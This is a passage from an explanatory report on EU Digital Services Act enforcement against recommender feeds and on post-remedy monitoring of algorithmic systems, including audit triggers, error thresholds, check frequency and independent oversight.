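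Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds, since they have the same duties to assess and reduce risks. So far, the Commission appears not to have turned any of its findings on recommender design into a final decision. Its first fine under the Act, issued to X in December 2025, concerned other matters, including verification badges and researchers' access to data. The Commission opened its investigation into Meta's addictive design in May 2024, and it was still under way on 1 December 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

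Meta accepted binding commitments on 30 November 2026, but they cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, which anyone can check by counting. A promise to make a feed "less focused on engagement" would also need a limit that can be measured, such as a maximum share of the score that may come from viewing time. The Commission's preliminary findings on scam advertisements, issued on 3 December (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*), again concern how Meta assesses and reduces risks.

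### Monitoring after the correction

A fix can stop working when the operator retunes the weights, retrains a model or starts using the system for different people. The monitoring plan therefore belongs in the same document as the remedy, with a limit for each metric.

| Measure | How often | What triggers a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each group, against evidence independent of the system | Monthly | The rate crosses its limit |
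| Share of each group that the system selects or promotes | Monthly | A change that the make-up of the cases does not explain |
| Outcomes compared with the forecast made before launch | As outcomes arrive | The forecast is wrong in the same direction twice running for one group |
| Upheld complaints and appeals | Monthly | Several of the same kind |
| Survey answers from a holdout and the current version | Every three months | Answers get worse while the launch measure improves |
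| Target, weights, limits and launch measure | At every change | A new target or launch measure, or a weight outside the range tested |

The last row uses a range because software that tunes weights continuously would trigger an alarm every day if any change counted. The auditor tests the formula at both ends of the range, and the operator can adjust the weights freely within it.

Setting the number of errors that triggers an audit means choosing between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose that an operator checks 1,000 cases a month in each of 20 groups, and that the normal error rate is 5 per cent, or 50 errors per group. If the trigger is 64 errors in a group, chance alone will cause about seven false alarms a year. If it is 71, there will be about one every two years. The higher trigger would almost certainly catch a rise to 10 per cent in the first month, but would take about a year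 on average to catch a rise to 6 per cent. The operator should also check each group's total over 12 months, because a rise from 600 errors to 720 is far too large to be chance.

How often to check a system should depend on both the possible loss and how fast the system changes. The Federal Reserve similarly ties the frequency of monitoring to a model's materiality, its nature and the availability of new data. A feed that changes daily and reaches millions of children needs more frequent checks than a hospital score that its vendor updates once a year. But even a stable score needs checking again when a hospital starts using it for patients unlike those in the original data.

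The plan should name a person who can restrict or suspend the system in response to the results without permission from the team that runs it. It should also require every alarm to be reported to the regulator, including those the operator considers false. The operator should keep at least one of the measures out of system tuning and staff bonuses so that the measure remains an independent check.
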